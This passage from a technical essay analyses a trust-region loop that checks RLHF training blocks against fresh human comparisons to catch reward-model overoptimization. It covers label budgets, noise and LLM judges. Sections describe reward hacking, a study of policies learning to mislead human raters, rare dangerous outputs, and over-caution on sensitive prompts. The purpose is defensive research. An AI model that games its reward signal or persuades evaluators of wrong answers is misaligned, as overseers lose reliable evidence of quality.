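Both win rates come from responses sampled from the two checkpoints themselves, so the ratio leaves out the sampling error that PPO's step limits address. It measures only how far the reward model's scoring of the change differs from people's judgement.

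The size of ρ also depends on the reward model's calibration. An overconfident model predicts win rates that are too extreme even on familiar responses, which lowers ρ everywhere. A developer can correct this before training by rescaling the scores until responses with a predicted win rate of 70% win 70% of the time.

### The loop

With that definition, the basic trust-region algorithm carries over almost unchanged:

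1. Train from the last accepted checkpoint until the policy's distance from it reaches the radius Δ.
2. Collect fresh comparisons between the two checkpoints and compute ρ.
3. If ρ is at least 0.25, accept the new checkpoint. Otherwise restore the old one, including the optimiser's internal state.
4. Halve Δ if ρ is below 0.25, double it if ρ is above 0.75, and otherwise keep it.
5. If ρ stays low after the radius shrinks, retrain the reward model on comparisons of the current policy's responses, then start again with a small radius.

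After a check, its labels can be used to train the next reward model. The next check needs new labels, because testing a reward model on comparisons it was trained on overestimates its accuracy.

After a rejection, the developer has to find out whether the block was too long or the reward model was steering the policy in the wrong direction. Trying a shorter block would help, but short blocks are expensive to check. A cheaper test, which needs no training, is to have people rate individual responses from the restored checkpoint and fit a straight line of ratings against proxy reward. For very short steps, ρ equals the slope of that line. If the ratings scatter around the line by 1.5 times the spread of the proxy reward, 1,000 ratings give the slope to within about 0.05. A slope below 0.25 means that a shorter block would probably fail too, so the reward model needs retraining.

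Choi and colleagues use the same kind of information to forecast gains before optimisation starts. In their example, 300 rated items are used to inform a decision about 1,000 new candidates. Such a forecast could set the first radius, but it can't replace the check after each block, because it describes ideal reweighting of existing responses and a trained policy may change in other ways.

### The closest published methods

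Every part of the loop already exists in some method, and one reinforcement-learning method has nearly all of them. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and Wen, 2019) introduces this method, STRO, which compares the gain predicted by TRPO's surrogate with the measured gain and uses the ratio to accept or reject each step and resize the region. After a rejection, STRO collects more experience from the unchanged policy and pools it with the old, which makes its estimates more accurate. After four rejections in a row, it accepts the best of the rejected candidates. STRO reached a higher peak reward than both PPO and TRPO on six of nine simulated robot tasks and eight of nine Atari games. It also changed how each step is solved, so the ratio may explain only part of the improvement, and its simulator supplied the true reward automatically.

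Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, study a problem closer to RLHF, where checking a step requires new data from people. A lender's scoring rule, for example, changes how applicants behave, so past data can't show how well a new rule will work. Their trust-region method tries the new rule, collects fresh samples and compares the actual improvement with the predicted one. In simulations based on credit and income data, methods that fitted a model of people's responses needed fewer samples when the model had the right form. When two groups responded in opposite directions, the trust-region method came closest to a solution on both datasets, while one of the model-based methods ended up further away than it started.

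For language models, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, test each update after copying it to the software that generates responses, and restore the previous checkpoint if it fails. The test guards against mismatches between that software and the training software. The rewards come from checkable answers, so there is no reward model to test. *QUATRO* (2026) gives language models an explicit trust region for each prompt, with a preset radius. The method from Sun and colleagues, which has "rejection" in its name, reduces the weight of individual samples and never tests a finished update.

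Research on *safe policy improvement* supplies a stricter rule for accepting steps: adopt a new policy only if the evidence shows with high confidence that it beats the old one. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) splits the data, chooses a candidate on one part, and computes on the other

lower bound = measured gain − z · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the measured gain per sample, n is the number of samples and z sets the confidence level. If the policy can't pass, the baseline stays in place.

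### A worked run

Suppose the controller runs on the illustrative reinforcement-learning curve with a = 1 and b = 0.3, and the proxy reward rises by 1 for each unit of distance. For very short blocks, ρ is the slope of the gold-reward curve, 0.7 − 0.3 log d. It falls below 0.25 at d = 4.5, where the KL is about 20 nats. By then the policy has about 80% of the peak gold reward and a fifth of the KL at which that peak occurs.

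Real blocks have finite length, so the controller doesn't stop at exactly that point. The table starts with a radius of 1 and assumes that every block pushes in the same direction, so that distances add up. For the win rates, it assumes that gold rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across responses and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| Block | Distance from reference | Predicted gain | Actual gain | ρ | Human win rate | Decision |
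|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67% | accept, double radius |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 68% | accept, keep radius |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 60% | accept, keep radius |
| 4 | 5 to 7 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 56% | reject, halve radius |
| 5 | 5 to 6 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 53% | reject, retrain reward model |

The policy ends at 25 nats with 84% of the peak gold reward. Halving the fourth block barely raised ρ, which suggests that the reward model's slope was the problem. The true slope at that point is 0.22, so no block starting there could pass, however short.

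The rejected blocks would still have improved the policy. The reason to reject them at a threshold of 0.25 is that each further nat brings little true reward and may reduce coherence or weaken earlier skills. A developer who wants to get closer to the peak could accept any block with a reliable gain and let the ratio control only the radius. Numerical optimisers often use a much lower threshold for accepting a step than for enlarging the region.

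The stopping point also depends heavily on the proxy's scale. If the proxy reward rose by 2 per unit of distance, the slope would cross 0.25 at 3.8 nats, with half the peak gain. If it rose by 0.5, the crossing would come at 46 nats, with 93% of the peak gain. The scale does not affect where ρ reaches zero. The proxy gain must also be measured in each block, since Gao and colleagues found that straight lines fitted to proxy scores extrapolate poorly.

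Using the ratio to set a radius may be awkward in practice. *Stochastic Dimension-reduced Second-order Methods for Policy Optimization* (2023) defines the same ratio for reinforcement learning, reports that the radius was hard to adjust, and switches to a penalty coefficient that sets the radius indirectly. An RLHF version could likewise use ρ to raise or lower β, which would give existing adaptive controllers the information about true quality that they lack.

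### How many labels does a check need?

The number of labeled comparisons needed depends on how much better the new checkpoint is. A two-sided test at the 5% level that detects a real difference 80% of the time needs roughly 2/(W − 0.5)² comparisons, where W is the new checkpoint's true win rate against the old one.

| True win rate of the newer checkpoint | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
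| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons. A check that can detect a 55% win rate would add about 1% to that number, and one that can detect a 52% win rate would add about 8%.

Halving the gain per check quadruples the comparisons each check needs and doubles the number of checks, so achieving the same total gain takes eight times as many labels. Suppose one block of training produces a checkpoint that beats its predecessor 60% of the time. Checking it takes about 190 comparisons. If the developer split the block into ten equal parts, each part would win about 51% of the time, and the ten checks would need about 196,000 comparisons in total. Checking every gradient step would require too many comparisons to be feasible.

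This calculation assumes that the gain shrinks in proportion to the block's length. Near the peak the gain shrinks faster, so the number of samples needed rises towards the worst case Chen and colleagues analysed for noisy trust regions, in which each halving of the radius multiplies that number by 16.

Longer blocks also make reward hacking easier to see, for reasons separate from noise. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a system that forecasts how learning from a new experience would change the policy, and rejects experiences whose effect looks harmful. The forecast prevented reward hacking when it covered enough updates for the experience to change the policy's behaviour, but comparing the policies before and after a single gradient step did not do so reliably.

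*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, recommends promoting a checkpoint only if its gain on at least 500 held-out samples exceeds the variation between random seeds. It also recommends a KL ceiling that developers calibrate on their own stable runs. With 500 pairwise labels, a developer could reliably detect a win rate of about 56%. That is enough labels for the first three blocks of the worked run, but slightly too few for the fourth.

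### Would noise make the ratio useless?

With 800 comparisons, the standard error of ρ in the worked run is about 0.05 for a block of length 2 and 0.10 for a block of length 1. The third block has a true ratio of 0.29, but its measured ratio could easily fall below the threshold. The controller would then go back to a distance of 3, halve the radius and try again. If all later measurements were accurate, it would stop at a distance between 4 and 4.5, with 76% to 80% of the peak gold reward instead of 84%. A wrong rejection therefore wastes labels and training time but does limited harm to the policy.

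Wrong acceptances are more dangerous. A block that brings no improvement passes a two-sided 5% test 2.5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten such blocks passes is 22%. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) addresses this risk by giving each test in a system that repeatedly modifies itself its own share of the permitted error. Lowering the chance of a wrong acceptance to 0.25% per check would raise the number of comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate from 780 to about 1,330. The paper also proves that the improvement lost to mistaken rejections shrinks exponentially as the validation sample grows.

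Published methods handle noise in the measured improvement in opposite ways. Du and colleagues add twice the permitted estimation error to the measurement, so they rarely reject a good step because of noise. Safe policy improvement instead subtracts a margin, which makes noise unlikely to get a bad step accepted. Subtracting seems safer against overoptimization, because small losses allowed at each check may add up over a run. A mistake in the radius is easier to reverse, so the unadjusted estimate should be enough there.

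A strict test can also miss small losses if the developer accepts blocks with no detectable change. Ten blocks that each win 49% of comparisons with the previous checkpoint would all pass, since detecting one such loss takes about 19,600 comparisons. But the last checkpoint would beat the first only about 40% of the time, which 190 comparisons can detect. The loop should therefore occasionally compare the current policy with a much older checkpoint, and return to the older one if it wins.

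### Rare failures that an average hides

A block could raise the win rate to 55% while making one response in a thousand dangerous. A check with 780 comparisons would miss that failure 46% of the time. Even if the check caught one dangerous response, the win rate would change by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

The best remedy is a separate safety test that can reject an update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) holds out some data, uses it to compute a high-confidence upper bound on the trained model's unsafe behaviour, and returns "No Solution Found" if the bound is too high. In the loop, the developer would then restore the previous checkpoint, whatever the value of ρ. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one response in a thousand is dangerous, a developer would need about 3,000 responses without a single failure.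 Prompts written to provoke failures would expose many of them sooner, but the failure rate on those prompts would be a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

Another option is to judge a policy by its worst results. *For SALE* (2023) replaces a saved reinforcement-learning policy only if the new policy's *minimum* score over a few test episodes is higher, and stops testing early if the new policy falls short. This works well when a simulator gives exact scores. With human ratings, the lowest score in a sample may reflect one careless rater, so a second person would have to confirm it.

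More common failures often occur mostly on one kind of prompt. For example, Anthropic's policy became too cautious about anything sensitive. Computing ρ separately for each kind of prompt would reveal this, but detecting a 55% win rate in each of five kinds takes about 3,900 comparisons in total.

### What if the policy learns to please the raters?

The ratio treats human choices as the true reward, so it fails wherever people can't tell which response is better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans Via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports that training made models better at convincing evaluators but no better at writing programs or answering questions about long stories.

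Researchers who later examined the code disputed how realistic the experiments were. In the story task, the policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each story, usually too few to answer the question, and the reward model received none of the story. They reran one setting with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose along with the proxy reward. When they truncated the stories again, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall during training, so truncation alone may not explain the original result. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. The original team replied that truncation is common in practice, and that it had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate evaluators who don't have time to read long sources.

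The criticism substantially weakens the study as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But the disputed condition is the main concern for an acceptance check. A rater who hasn't read the story can judge only whether an answer sounds right. If the reward model learned from raters who hadn't read it either, both will overrate the same persuasive answers, and ρ will stay high while accuracy falls.

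The check's labels can be better than the training labels because the check needs far fewer of them. A developer could give the check's raters source documents, fact-checking tools and more time, and could include questions with known answers. The policy also has little opportunity to adapt to these raters at first, because each decision to accept or reject gives at most one bit of information about their preferences, whereas training against a reward model gives feedback on every response. That protection weakens once the check's labels help train the next reward model, so some raters' labels should never enter training. For work that even careful experts can't evaluate, the loop has no good source of true reward, and a high ρ would give false confidence.

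### Can a language model do the labelling?

A language-model judge could make 19,600 comparisons affordable, but it may share the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the judge makes no other errors and shares a fraction s of the reward model's error about a block's gain. Then

measured ρ = ρ + s · (1 − ρ)

If the true ratio is −0.2 and the judge shares half of the error (s = 0.5), the measured ratio is 0.4, and the controller accepts a block that made the policy worse. At the peak of the gold-reward curve, where ρ is zero, a judge that shares only a quarter of the error gives a measured ratio of 0.25. More comparisons would reduce the noise in the measured ratio but not this bias.

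It is better to let the judge label every pair, have people label a random subset, and use the differences on that subset to correct the judge's average. This removes the judge's bias relative to people, whatever causes it. But if the judge and people agree on 80% of pairs, this method cuts the human labels needed by at most 36%, from 4,900 to about 3,100 for a 52% win rate. At 70% agreement, the reduction is at most 16%. Since the labellers in the summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, a reduction much above a third seems unlikely.

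Choi and colleagues similarly treat a GPT-4o judge as another proxy to calibrate against human ratings. Their test used one collection of rated summaries and very small policy movements, so it doesn't show how reliable a judge would be after a long training run.

### When would the loop beat a tuned β?

With a frozen reward model, the loop probably wouldn't produce a better policy than a well-tuned β. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected gold reward much as early stopping did. If that holds here, both methods only set how far the policy moves along the same curve. On the illustrative curve, a perfectly tuned β reaches the peak of 3.1, while the loop with a threshold of 0.25 stops at 2.6.

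Developers can also find a good stopping point by saving checkpoints through one long run and labelling them afterwards. Dai and colleagues did something similar for one of their baselines, using a gold model's scores to find the proxy point. The loop would need about as many labels as searching saved checkpoints. It would mainly save the computing time that a long run uses beyond the peak, minus the time the loop loses on rejected blocks. In the worked run, rejected blocks account for 3 of the 8 units of distance the policy travelled.

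The loop is more useful when the reward model can be retrained. A low ratio shows when to retrain it, and the check has already collected some labels on the current policy's responses. At 800 comparisons per check, the five checks in the worked run would use 4,000 labels, the same number that Wolf and colleagues used over four rounds of retraining. In their experiments, policies that continued from an overoptimized checkpoint often failed to recover, even with new reward models. Restoring the last good checkpoint might avoid that, but nobody has tested it in iterated RLHF.

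The loop is also attractive for a single expensive run on a new task, where a developer can't afford to train several policies with different values of β and has no earlier run to copy a value from. It would be most useful there if raters can check the answers and early progress is fast enough that each block wins at least 55% of comparisons.

A fixed β is the better choice for a recipe that a developer repeats many times with similar data, because one round of tuning serves all the runs. It is also better for late refinements that win only 51% or 52% of comparisons, where the checks could take more work than the improvement is worth. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that extra checks mostly used up samples when the fitted model had the right form. Where a program can verify every answer, human labels would add little, because the measured reward is already the intended one, apart from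 flaws in the program.
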